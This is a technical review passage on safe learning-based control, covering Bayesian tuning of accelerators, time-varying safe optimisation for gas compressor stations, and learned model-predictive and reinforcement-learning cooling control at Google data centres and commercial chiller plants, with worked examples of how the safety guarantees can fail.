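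*Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (Hassan, Shelbaya et al., 2026) describes a different way to make the search smaller. At the Canadian laboratory TRIUMF, a simulation of the accelerator sets the focusing of the beam, and Bayesian optimisation only steers it. The control system limits each device's range and rate of change, and has interlocks on beam loss. In three experiments, this method reached a good setting in a sixth to a quarter of the trials that a fully Bayesian search needed, which also meant fewer chances of tripping the machine.

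Drift is a harder problem for all of these methods. At SuperKEKB the best settings change unpredictably within a few hours, a problem Kato and Mitsuka leave to future work. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods to handle drift on a linear accelerator at Los Alamos. Step-limited Bayesian optimisation finds a good region using simulations and past data. Extremum seeking then wobbles each setting slightly at its own frequency so that the settings move, on average, in the direction that improves the result. It needs no model and has a fixed maximum step, so it can follow the drift indefinitely.

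In simulations with regular drift, the combination and extremum seeking alone both kept an average of about 82% of the particles in the beam, compared with 77% when the settings were left unchanged. Extremum seeking alone did badly at the start, and in its worst 1% of cases it kept about 70% of the particles, compared with 75% for the combination in its own worst 1%.

On the real machine, Leon and colleagues could change the phase of the accelerating field by at most 0.05 degrees per step and 1 degree overall, compared with a range of 3 degrees either side in the simulation data. The combined method still cut losses by about 25%, though they had time for only one run of each version. They also managed to calibrate their simulation model against machine data from the previous week or month, but the calibration failed with three months of data.

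## Running gas compressors when demand changes

Compressor stations along a gas pipeline raise the pressure to keep the gas moving. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) simulates a station with three identical compressors side by side. Each day the controller chooses the flow through each compressor, in kilograms per second. It tries to use as little power as possible while delivering enough gas and keeping every compressor within its flow limits. A day's choice has no effect on later days in the simulation, so this is another safe bandit problem, but one in which the demand and the flow limits change from day to day.

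### Flow limits and wear

A compressor goes into surge when too little gas flows through it. The gas then repeatedly reverses direction, which can wreck the machine. The highest safe flow depends on the compressor's maximum speed and on choking, the point at which no more gas can pass through. These limits vary with the compressor head, the energy the machine adds to each kilogram of gas. The head is higher when the compressor has to raise the pressure further.

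According to Li and colleagues' formulas, each compressor may carry between 116.5 and 229.3 kg/s at a head of 120,000 joules per kilogram. At 150,000 joules per kilogram, the range narrows to 129.0–213.9 kg/s. A flow of 120 kg/s is therefore safe at the lower head but causes surge at the higher one.

In this model, wear raises the power a compressor needs, by about 5% for one that is 5% degraded, but does not change its flow limits. The way of sharing the flow that uses the least power therefore shifts over time. On a real machine, wear may change the limits too.

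Engineers often replace the curved limits with straight lines. The lines that Li and colleagues use allow flows of 113.5 to 240.1 kg/s at a head of 120,000, a range that extends past the true limits at both ends. Measuring the true limits would mean running the compressor close to them.

### Why SafeOpt keeps outdated settings

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) points out that SafeOpt's safe set can never shrink, because SafeOpt keeps an old confidence bound wherever it is tighter than the new one. This is sound if the function doesn't change, since a correct lower bound then stays correct.

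At the station, SafeOpt fails as soon as the head changes. Suppose it learns that 120 kg/s is safe at a head of 120,000. If the head then rises to 150,000, the surge limit rises above 120 kg/s, but SafeOpt keeps that flow in its safe set. Even a new reading showing the flow 9 kg/s below the limit does not remove it, because the algorithm keeps the higher of the old and new lower bounds.

Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2024), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, produced this failure on a small drone. They tuned its position controller with SafeOpt and then changed the gains of another controller on board. In simulation, SafeOpt crashed the drone in all 50 runs when it kept exploring, because its safe set was out of date. It never crashed the drone when it had stopped exploring after 15 rounds and settled on one controller.

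### How TVSafeOpt works

Li and colleagues' algorithm, TVSafeOpt, lets safety certificates expire. They write each limit as a function c(x, t) that must stay at or above zero, where x is the setting and t is the time. The designer supplies a number L(t), the most that any of these functions can change between step t and the next. As in SafeOpt, the designer also supplies Lₓ, the steepest slope between neighbouring settings. Each round then goes as follows:

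1. Fit a Gaussian process to each function over settings and time together. The kernel multiplies a factor for the distance between two settings by a factor for the time between two readings, so old readings gradually lose influence.
2. Widen the previous confidence interval by L(t − 1) at both ends, and keep the part that overlaps the new Gaussian process interval.
3. Rebuild the safe set. A setting x′ belongs to it if, for every limit, some x in the previous safe set has l(x) − Lₓ·d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ 0, where l is the lower end of the interval and d is distance.
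4. If the safe set is empty, stop.
5. Otherwise try the expander or possible optimum with the widest interval, as in SafeOpt.

The second step makes the lower bound

lₜ(x) = max{lₜ₋₁(x) − L(t − 1), m(x) − √β s(x)},

so without useful new data it falls by L at every step.

Take one compressor and only its surge limit. Li and colleagues measure flow in units of 200 kg/s, so a lower bound of 0.30 means that the flow is at least 60 kg/s above the limit. Let L be 0.05, which allows the limit to rise by 10 kg/s a day. Lₓ is 1, since cutting the flow by some amount cuts the margin by the same amount. With no new data, the certificate runs down like this:

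| Days without new data | Lower bound l | l − L | Flow reduction still certified (kg/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.05 | setting leaves the safe set |

On day 6 the flow is still provably at or above the limit, but TVSafeOpt drops the setting because the final L(t) in the third step is an allowance for the following day. The controller can recertify a setting only by taking readings at or near it, and it tries just one setting a day. The safe set therefore tends to shrink around recently tried settings.

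Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set respects every limit at every step of the run. The proof requires the starting settings to be safe only at the start. It also needs a bound on the norm of the functions, which Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive from engineering knowledge.

### Results on the simulated station

The data on demand, head and wear came from an earlier doctoral thesis and covered roughly 80 days. The learners chose among 216,000 combinations of flows, with measurement noise of about 2 kg/s. The simulation required only 67% of the demand figure, while the basic starting setting delivered all of it, so there was plenty of room at first. Li and colleagues ran each method ten times from different starting sets and compared the two learners with a controller that uses the straight-line limits:

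| Compared with the linear approximation | SafeOpt | TVSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe settings in the safe set | −89.2% | −96.8% |
| Coverage of the truly safe region | −35.7% | −61.0% |
| Cumulative regret | +95.8% | +178.3% |

Compared with SafeOpt's, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 70.4% fewer unsafe settings but covered 39.3% less of the truly safe region, and its regret was 42.1% higher.

The first row counts the unsafe settings that each method classified as safe, not the number of times it broke a limit. The two can differ because a controller may try some of those settings often and others never. The study therefore doesn't give the probability of a violation for the flows the station would actually have run. Part of the improvement comes from classifying fewer settings as safe. If the figures are counts, the number of unsafe settings per truly safe one fell by about half.

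The regret figures are also hard to compare directly, because the linear controller starts with formulas for the limits, which the learners have to discover. A controller that breaks the demand limit uses less power because it moves less gas, which may make the less cautious methods look more efficient than they are.

Guarding against change does not always reduce performance. In an artificial test with two variables, where the safe region moved back and forth every 50 steps, TVSafeOpt's regret was 66.9% lower than SafeOpt's. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result on the compressors to the small safe sets and to how much the power function changes between trials. They expect tighter bounds on the rate of change to recover some of the lost performance.

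*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) notes that when the objective keeps changing, an algorithm generally cannot achieve sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss per step does not shrink to zero. An owner should therefore budget for the resulting extra power as a running cost rather than a one-time cost of learning.

### The version without slope bounds

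The compressor simulation probably used a modified version of the controller in the theorem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Lₓ and L(t) are hard to estimate, and their appendix gives a version that needs neither. This version counts a setting as safe if the lower confidence bound for every limit is at least zero. The appendix lists the kernels for the compressor study but no values for Lₓ or L(t), and the reproducibility statement describes this modification as necessary for practical implementation.

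The safety theorem does not cover the modified version. One of the paper's lemmas implies that this version would still be safe if the confidence bounds were valid, but their validity again depends on the norm of a function, which now takes both settings and time as inputs.

Without L(t), the kernel's time lengthscale determines how quickly certificates expire. Li and colleagues set it to 70 days for the demand limit and 80 days for the flow limits. One day after a single noise-free reading, the demand margin has a standard deviation of 0.014. Bounds of two standard deviations therefore allow for a rise in demand of about 8.5 kg/s, which is small for a station that carries several hundred kg/s.

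More recent work also relies on a bound on the norm instead of L(t). *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a kernel over settings and time, predicts one step ahead, and derives the required continuity from the norm bound, so the designer has one fewer number to supply.

### Choosing L(t)

An operator can work out part of L(t) from the physics. If the head can rise from 120,000 to 150,000 in a day, the surge limit rises by 12.5 kg/s and the upper limit falls by 15.4 kg/s, so L(t) must be at least 0.08. Changes in demand are harder to bound, because they depend on customers and the weather. Past records show only the largest change so far, so they can't provide the upper bound on L(t) that a safety guarantee requires.

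TVSafeOpt also applies the same L(t) to every limit and to the power function, so the one that changes fastest sets the margin for all of them. A jump of 100 kg/s in demand changes the demand margin by 0.335. With L(t) that large, the setting in the worked example loses its certificate immediately, even if the surge limit has not moved. The safety proof would still hold with a separate bound for each limit, which would avoid this problem.

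A generous L(t) also makes the paper's performance guarantee trivial. The guarantee applies only once the problem stops changing, and it requires a margin equal to the sum of all the L(t). Twenty days at 0.05 add up to 1.0, or 200 kg/s, which is wider than the whole range of safe flows at either head. With that margin, the theorem guarantees no improvement over the starting settings.

### When the safe set is empty

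TVSafeOpt stops when it can't certify any setting as safe, either because no safe setting remains or because the bounds have become too conservative to identify one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly recommends that robots pause physical exploration if no available trial supports safe continuation. A robot can often stand still while it waits, but shutting down a compressor station violates the demand limit.

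The station therefore needs a fallback controller, which TVSafeOpt does not include. Running each compressor at 200 kg/s would stay within the flow limits at both heads above and deliver 600 kg/s. By Li and colleagues' power formula, this would take about 93 megawatts at the lower head with unworn machines. If 390 kg/s were enough that day, running each compressor at 130 kg/s would take about 57 megawatts. The station could accept this power use for a day or two, but if L(t) emptied the safe set every week, the fallback would use up much of what the learning saves.

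### Measuring the cause of the change

Operators measure both head and demand, so they can account for much of the change at a station. A contextual method adds these measurements to the model as inputs that the controller can observe but not choose. With head as a context, the flow limits become fixed functions again, and a reading taken at a head of 120,000 stays useful whenever that head returns. The controller does not need to learn the demand limit, because it can add up the three flows and compare the total with the day's requirement.

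*Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a radiator valve in a simulated room. The controller's gains determine how strongly the valve reacts to an error in room temperature. Each morning the algorithm reads the outside temperature and calculates which gains are safe for it. It then picks the safe gains with the lowest plausible penalty, which combines warm-up time, overshoot, valve movement and energy use.

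Fiducioso and colleagues simulated one heating season with weather data from Zug in Switzerland. The median cost was 32% lower than with the manufacturer's fixed gains. The same method saved 28% without safety limits, and 24% without the outside temperature as well. The safety limits increased savings by avoiding expensive trials in the first weeks. They were set so that 97.5% of past values satisfied them, but the researchers report no count of violations, so the experiment provides little evidence about violation probability.

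Contextual methods don't account for unmeasured changes. Fiducioso and colleagues treat sunshine, open windows and people in the room as random noise with zero mean. That may be reasonable for an open window, but wear shifts a compressor's performance in the same direction for months. If a model treats wear as noise, it averages old readings with new ones, and its uncertainty shrinks around an outdated estimate. The method can also miss changes that happen after the context is measured, such as a cold front at noon.

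A demand forecast would help with the noon problem. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for constraints that adapt to context, because those fixed at design time can become unsafe or needlessly cautious. *Violation-aware contextual Bayesian optimization for controller performance optimization with unmodeled constraints* allows a budget of violations as ambient conditions vary, so it is unsuitable for a limit like surge.

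Context and L(t) would work well together, because if the model already accounts for head and demand, L(t) has to cover only the remaining changes, mainly wear. If wear moves the surge limit by 0.1 kg/s a day, L(t) is 0.0005, and the certificate in the worked example lasts about 600 days instead of five.

### Restarting after a change

Holzapfel and colleagues' method runs SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds, then keeps the best controller it has found. Throughout, it compares each result with the Gaussian process prediction. If the gap exceeds a threshold that depends on the model's uncertainty and the noise, the method discards the old data, switches to a fallback controller and explores again from there. It does not require measuring the cause of a change or knowing a bound on the rate of change.

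The safety argument requires the fallback controller to be safe in every condition that can arise. It also assumes that the method detects every change that matters, that conditions hold steady for a minimum time between changes, and that the setting in use when a change occurs does not cause a failure. The last assumption is demanding for compressors because a sudden rise in head could put a machine into surge before the controller has a reading to compare, so an interlock would have to handle that first event.

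On the real drone, the event-triggered method had no crashes after the change in gains, while both versions of SafeOpt crashed in two runs out of ten. The version that had stopped exploring had been safe in simulation, so its crashes suggest that the assumption about surviving the change is fragile on hardware. (The simulated change in gains was also milder.)

Slow drift is the method's other weakness. Suppose the surge limit rises by 0.5 kg/s a day, the prediction is roughly the average of all readings so far, and the trigger fires when the two differ by 5 kg/s. The average rises half as fast as the limit, so the gap takes about 20 days to reach 5 kg/s. By then the limit has risen by 10 kg/s, and any setting that started with a smaller margin is unsafe. In Li and colleagues' artificial test, an event-triggered version of SafeOpt detected one shift of the safe region and missed a later one.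 Its safe sets held 84.4% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, compared with 99.99% fewer for TVSafeOpt.

By contrast, the compressor data had such large changes in demand, head and wear that the trigger fired too often, and the safe set was soon empty.

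## Learning to cool a Google server floor in three hours

The accelerator and the compressor station were bandit problems. A server floor is not, because it stores heat, so a controller has to predict how an action will play out over the next few minutes. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe a controller that learned to do this on a working Google floor, with three hours of exploration and no simulator. (MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) covers a separate system, which manages cooling at several Google data centres by itself.)

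### The floor and its existing controllers

The floor has dozens of air handlers. Each one draws in hot air from the servers, cools it with chilled water and blows it into a cold aisle, where the servers take it in again. A controller can set each unit's fan speed and how far its water valve opens. The aim is to use as little power and water as possible while keeping the cold-aisle temperature and the air-pressure difference between aisles close to their upper bounds, but never above them.

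Before the experiment, every air handler had its own PID controller, a standard industrial type that reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Each controller kept the air leaving its unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering the unit. The controllers did not regulate the cold-aisle temperature directly because it responds slowly and depends on several units. Some units could end up doing little while others ran at full capacity, so a supervisory program had to rebalance them.

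### A linear model with few unknowns

Lazic and colleagues modelled the whole floor with one linear equation:

x[t] = Σ Aₖx[t − k] + Σ Bₖu[t − k] + C d[t − 1], with k running from 1 to 5.

Here x holds the temperatures and pressures, and u holds the fan speeds and valve openings. The disturbances d are the temperature of the entering water and the servers' power use. A step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses the last two and a half minutes of readings. The controller has to learn the matrices Aₖ, Bₖ and C, and it starts from a model that predicts no change.

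Without further assumptions, three hours would be far too short to estimate the model's coefficients. With 60 air handlers, for example, the model would use five past values of each of 120 controls. That makes 600 unknown coefficients for every sensor, before counting the other inputs, but three hours contain only 360 steps.

The floor plan removes most of these unknowns. Lazic and colleagues let each cold-aisle temperature depend on at most the six nearest air handlers, and each pressure on at most the ten nearest. The temperature of the air leaving a unit depends only on readings and controls at that unit, which leaves 21 coefficients. Parts of the floor with the same layout also share coefficients. If all 60 units shared them, three hours of data would provide 21,600 examples for estimating those 21 coefficients.

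### Exploring inside a fixed range

To collect the data, the controller moved every fan and valve at random. For each control, the next value was

u[t + 1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with v drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ.

The range from u_min to u_max came from historical data, and Δ caps the change per step because abrupt changes can wear out the hardware. Suppose a fan may run between 40% and 80% of full speed, Δ is 5 percentage points, and the fan starts at 76%:

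| Step | Random change | Speed before clipping | Speed after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.1 | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| 2 | +4.2 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| 3 | +1.5 | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| 4 | −2.4 | 77.6% | 77.6% |

A smaller Δ is gentler on the fan but covers the range more slowly. When Δ is 5 points, the typical distance travelled matches the width of the range only after about 190 steps, or an hour and a half. If there are no historical data, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

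### Planning with the model

After exploration, the controller switched to model-predictive control, using the learned model to make a new short-term plan for all the air handlers every 30 seconds. Frequent replanning limits the effect of model errors, since each new plan starts from fresh measurements.

Each plan minimises a sum of q(x − x_sp)² terms for the temperatures and pressures and r(u − u_min)² terms for the fans and valves. x_sp is the setpoint, and the weights q and r set how much a deviation from it matters compared with power and water. The plan must keep every control within its range and every change to a control within Δ, but it has no corresponding limit on temperature.

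A controller of this kind can keep the air warmer than the setpoint in order to run the fan more slowly. Suppose a fan must run at 60% to hold the setpoint, its minimum is 40%, and each point of fan speed changes the temperature by 0.1 °C. With q = 1 and r = 0.001, the steady fan speed with the lowest total penalty is 58.2%, which leaves the air 0.18 °C too warm. An operator with a hard temperature limit therefore has to put the setpoint some distance below that limit. The penalty is also the same for air that is 1 °C too cold as for air that is 1 °C too warm.

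### Three hours against a week of records

Lazic and colleagues trained the same type of model on three sets of data and let each version control the floor's cooling for about a day. The first set covered three hours of random exploration. The second held a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data. The third covered three hours in which the controller always took the action within the safe range that looked best under its current model.

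The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, as the planner's objective measures it. It includes only times when, and units where, the temperature was within 0.25 °C of its setpoint and the pressure was similarly close.

| Entering water | Server load (share of maximum) | Exploration | PID records | No exploratory actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20.5 °C | up to 0.7 | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
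| above 20.5 °C | up to 0.7 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| up to 20.5 °C | above 0.7 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| above 20.5 °C | above 0.7 | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| all | all | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

Warmer water during much of its test doesn't fully explain the high cost of the version without exploratory actions. If all three versions had faced the first one's mix of conditions, their average costs would still be about 110, 118 and 137.

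Exploration's advantage over the PID records is less certain. Over all the data, including times when the floor was off target, the average costs were almost the same, at 115.9 for exploration and 116.6 for the records. The model trained on the records was on target less often, 77.2% of the time compared with 85.8%, so exploration seems to have improved accuracy as well as cost. However, each model was tested for only one day.

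### Why routine records teach so little

In routine operation, the controller's actions depend on the same temperatures that the model is trying to predict. Let x be how far the cold aisle is above its target, in °C, and u how far the valve is open beyond its usual position, in percentage points. Suppose the true response is x[t + 1] = 0.9x[t] − 0.1u[t] plus noise, and the existing controller always sets u[t] = 2x[t]. The records then fit all of these equations equally well:

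- x[t + 1] = 0.9x[t] − 0.1u[t], in which opening the valve cools the air
- x[t + 1] = 0.7x[t], in which the valve does nothing
- x[t + 1] = 0.5x[t] + 0.1u[t], in which opening the valve warms the air

More records of the same kind would not help. Adding a random change v to the valve setting makes it possible to estimate the valve's effect, because x[t + 1] is now 0.7x[t] − 0.1v[t] plus noise, and v does not depend on the temperature. The error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the size of v and to the square root of the number of steps. If safety requires random changes half as large, reaching the same accuracy takes four times as long.

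Google's records had a similar problem. The PID controllers kept the leaving air at a fixed offset above the entering water, so a model could predict one temperature from the other without learning anything about the valve. Lazic and colleagues add that when readings barely vary, a model may learn to predict no change. During normal control, their system therefore updates its model only with examples where its prediction was off by more than two standard deviations.

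*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a similar example of a plant whose parameters can be identified when it runs alone but not when a controller acts on it. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that records can still suffice if the controller is complex enough, or slow enough to react, compared with the plant. In the valve example, a controller that responded to the previous temperature instead of the present one would separate the two effects. This may be why the model from PID records could run Google's floor at all. Methods that learn only from records need those records to contain such variation.

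Routine operation can mislead engineers too. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes an Australian sugar mill whose controller adjusted a flap to regulate the mill's torque. Experiments with large random changes to the flap (20% of full scale) and the mill's speed (30%) showed that the flap had almost no effect on torque. The engineers accepted this only after a separate test of about eight minutes with the controller switched off. The old controller had worked, though slowly, because its two loops happened to correct the flap indirectly.

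### Savings over the PID controllers

Lazic and colleagues compared their system with the PID controllers, using the same targets for leaving-air temperature. They ran their system for a day and the PID controllers for a week. Their system's average cost was 116.7, compared with 142.2 for PID control. Most of the advantage came at high server load. With warm water and high load, their system's cost was 128.7, compared with 187.8 for PID control. With cool water and low load, the PID controllers were cheaper, at 95.3 compared with 106.4. The PID controllers also held the temperature closer to its target.

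Those figures overstate the savings, because real bills do not rise with the square of fan speed. In dollars, the learned controller cost 6% less than the PID controllers when it had the same type of target, and 9.3% less when it regulated the cold aisles directly. Lazic and colleagues attribute the potential saving of about 9% partly to joint control of all the units and partly to running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, which uses up some of the margin below the limits.

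### What the range does and does not guarantee

The clipping formula guarantees that no fan or valve leaves its range or moves too fast, but it doesn't guarantee that temperatures stay within bounds. A conference referee for *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* asked whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration. The published paper describes only the limits on the controls and doesn't report how often any temperature exceeded a bound.

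A range that is safe for each control separately may not be safe for all of them together. The records might include every fan at 40% at some time, but never six neighbouring fans at 40% with their valves nearly closed. Lazic and colleagues say that the PID controllers covered only a narrow part of the possible combinations, leaving much of the permitted range untested. Random exploration is unlikely to reach the worst combination. If six independent fans each spend a tenth of their time near the minimum, all six are near it together about a millionth of the time. The planner is more likely to choose that combination because its objective rewards low settings on every unit at once.

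The range also doesn't change with server load, so settings that were safe at 70% load may overheat the aisle at 95%. The controller regulates the median reading of each local group of sensors, which protects it against a faulty sensor, but one server can overheat while the median stays on target.

### Bounding the temperature as well

A year earlier, a Google team with several of the same members had worked out how to include temperature limits. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, assume that the operator knows one safe action, such as running the fans and water at very high settings. Their algorithm then finds out how far it can move from that action:

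1. Estimate the linear model from the data so far, and calculate a distance ε such that the true model lies within ε of the estimate with 95% probability.
2. Consider all actions within a distance δ of the safe action.
3. Search for the worst case, meaning the model within ε and the sequence of 20 such actions that together produce the highest temperature.
4. If even the worst case respects the limit, try a larger δ. Otherwise, try a smaller one.
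5. Explore at random among the permitted actions, then update the model and repeat.

The algorithm checks whole sequences because a step that is safe now can still make a later violation unavoidable, as when the inlet air temperature is already close to its limit and rising.

The bound ε is proportional to 1/√(nλ), where n is the number of examples and λ measures variation in the combination of readings and actions that varied least. For the PID controller that always set u = 2x, u − 2x never varied, so λ is zero and the bound is infinite.

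Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fan coil, a unit similar to the air handlers. They based the simulation on a Google cooling system. The method needs a very accurate model. Once the possible error exceeded 2.15% of the model's size, it could certify only the original safe action. Before learning can start, an operator must therefore also know that a small region around that action is safe. Learning was faster when the method explored around up to 14 safe actions instead of one. After 20,000 examples, the bound on the error had fallen to about 1.1%, though the actual error was a fifth of that.

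Collecting those examples on one fan coil would take almost seven days, not counting the time to return it to its starting state between runs. With shared coefficients, 56 units could collect as many in three hours. But neighbouring units affect one another's temperatures, so the algorithm would have to check their actions jointly.

The guarantee in these experiments is also weaker than a hard limit. Lu and colleagues tested only whether the expected temperature stayed below the limit, and if the expected temperature is exactly at the limit, symmetric noise puts half the readings above it. Their worst-case search can miss the true worst case because it improves a random starting guess step by step.

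*Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) avoids that search. The method adds bounded random noise to the actions of a safe controller, which is designed by solving an optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. Any solution guarantees that temperatures and controls stay within their limits indefinitely, for every disturbance up to a stated size. The designer must supply an initial model and a correct bound on its error.

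When disturbances have no maximum size, a safety guarantee can only limit the probability of a violation. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, start from a controller known to be safe and bound that probability at each step, but even a small probability adds up over a year of 30-second steps. Liu and Khosravi (2026), in *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, lower the permitted probability with each update of the model. If it starts at 0.5% and halves each time, for example, the total never exceeds 1%. Their method needs no informative data at the start, but it does need a correct statistical description of what the plant might be like, and they tested it only in simulation.

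### Changes in server load

When planning, Lazic and colleagues' controller assumes that server load and water temperature will stay at their latest values. If a large batch of jobs will start in two minutes, the controller doesn't respond until the power reading rises, and the extra cooling then takes time to reach the racks. Replanning every 30 seconds shortens the delay but can't remove it. The team suggests planning with predicted loads, or learning several linear models for different conditions. They also acknowledge that drift and rare conditions might require further exploration, which they did not study.

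Constant load is a less plausible assumption for servers that run AI. In *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*, Abera and Chen (2026) argue that requests to language models vary too quickly for cooling methods designed around older servers. Their framework forecasts the workload, and its cooling planner treats the maximum temperatures of the aisle, the return air and the chips as constraints instead of penalties. But these constraints apply to predicted temperatures, and the chip-temperature model has a typical error of 1.5 °C, so a plan that runs up to the chip limit could exceed it by about that much. They tested the planner on a physics-based model, not on a working floor.

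Training can cause even faster changes. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) estimates that the power demand of an 80,000-chip cluster could swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds. No air handler can respond that quickly, but stored heat smooths out such brief swings. A long job that starts or stops without warning is probably a greater problem for cooling. Google Cloud describes software that reduces power fluctuations at their source by evening out the activity of Google's own AI chips.

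## Cooling commercial buildings without a simulator

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres. Operators had to enter the settings by hand, which they found too much work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced a version that controls the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It then sends the data centre the most efficient combination that meets its safety constraints.

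DeepMind and Google later adapted this approach to ordinary commercial buildings. They had no accurate simulator of the cooling plants, so the controller had to learn on the plants themselves.

### Google's eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms:

- The system estimates its uncertainty and discards settings in which it has low confidence.
- Software in the cloud checks each action against the operators' limits, and the data centre's own control system checks it again against a separate set.
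- Continuous monitoring detects violations of the safety constraints.
- After a violation, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- A smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during the switch.
- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules run the plant whenever the learned controller does not.
- Operators can override the system at any time.

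The first two act before a setting takes effect, and they can miss a setting that looks acceptable but overheats the hall. The automatic switch responds only after a violation, so its trigger must be stricter than the hard limit it protects.

Google also restricted the controller to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even so, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. The comparison is with the sites' historical performance, so other changes at the plants may account for part of the gain. Gamble and Gao do not say how often the system broke a constraint or handed control back.

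### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the commercial version, BCOOLER, much more fully in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems, on two chiller plants. One cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other cools a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

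In such a plant, chillers cool the water that circulates through the building. A second water loop carries the heat to cooling towers, which release it outdoors by evaporation. A program of fixed rules, called the sequence of operations, conventionally decides which machines run and at what setpoints. BCOOLER takes over 12 of these decisions, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps, while the existing control loops still move the valves and motors. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement supervisory and reviews three alternatives, in which the learner tunes a conventional loop, replaces it, or works together with model-predictive control.

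BCOOLER works as follows:

1. Each day, it retrains ten neural networks on the data collected so far. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. From 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings, each network predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. It also predicts the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited readings will reach in that time.
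2. Every five minutes, it generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Most are close to the current settings, with a few further away.
3. For each combination, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten predictions for every limited reading. If a reading has an upper limit u, it removes the combinations for which μ + ασ > u.
4. On 95% of steps, it picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power, after adding α standard deviations as a penalty for uncertainty.
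5. On the other 5%, it explores. It subtracts the α standard deviations instead of adding them and draws at random, favouring combinations that might turn out to use little power.

There are 288 five-minute steps in a day, so BCOOLER explores about 14 times a day. The limits apply to these trials as well.

Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7.2 °C, and for one combination the ten networks predict a peak of 6.8 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. With α = 1, the setting Luo and colleagues used, the combination passes because 6.8 + 0.3 = 7.1 °C is below the limit. It would fail with α = 2, which gives 6.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.4 °C.

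The method plans only 15 minutes ahead, so it is debatable whether it counts as reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues describe it as a form of policy iteration, a standard technique of repeatedly evaluating and improving the current policy. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) accepts BCOOLER as a field case of reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data centre system, because no public primary source confirms that it is more than predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. For safety, the short horizon matters more than this classification, because the filter cannot detect a violation that will occur in 20 minutes.

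### Why α does not give a violation probability

The test μ + ασ ≤ u resembles the confidence bound that Kirschner and colleagues used on the proton accelerator, but here σ measures only how much the ten networks disagree. If the prediction errors were normal with standard deviation σ, the combination in the example would have a 9% chance of exceeding 7.2 °C, and one that only just passed at α = 1 would have a 16% chance.

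Even if the networks predict the average peak perfectly, the actual peak varies randomly from one occasion to the next because people come and go and clouds block the sun. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and is independent of the networks' error, the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58 °C. The probability of exceeding the limit is then 25%.

The networks can also make the same error, since they learn from the same records. Suppose they predict 6.8 °C with a standard deviation of only 0.05 °C, but a technician has just recalibrated a sensor and it now reads 0.5 °C higher. The peak reading will be about 7.3 °C, yet the combination passes the test for any α up to 8.

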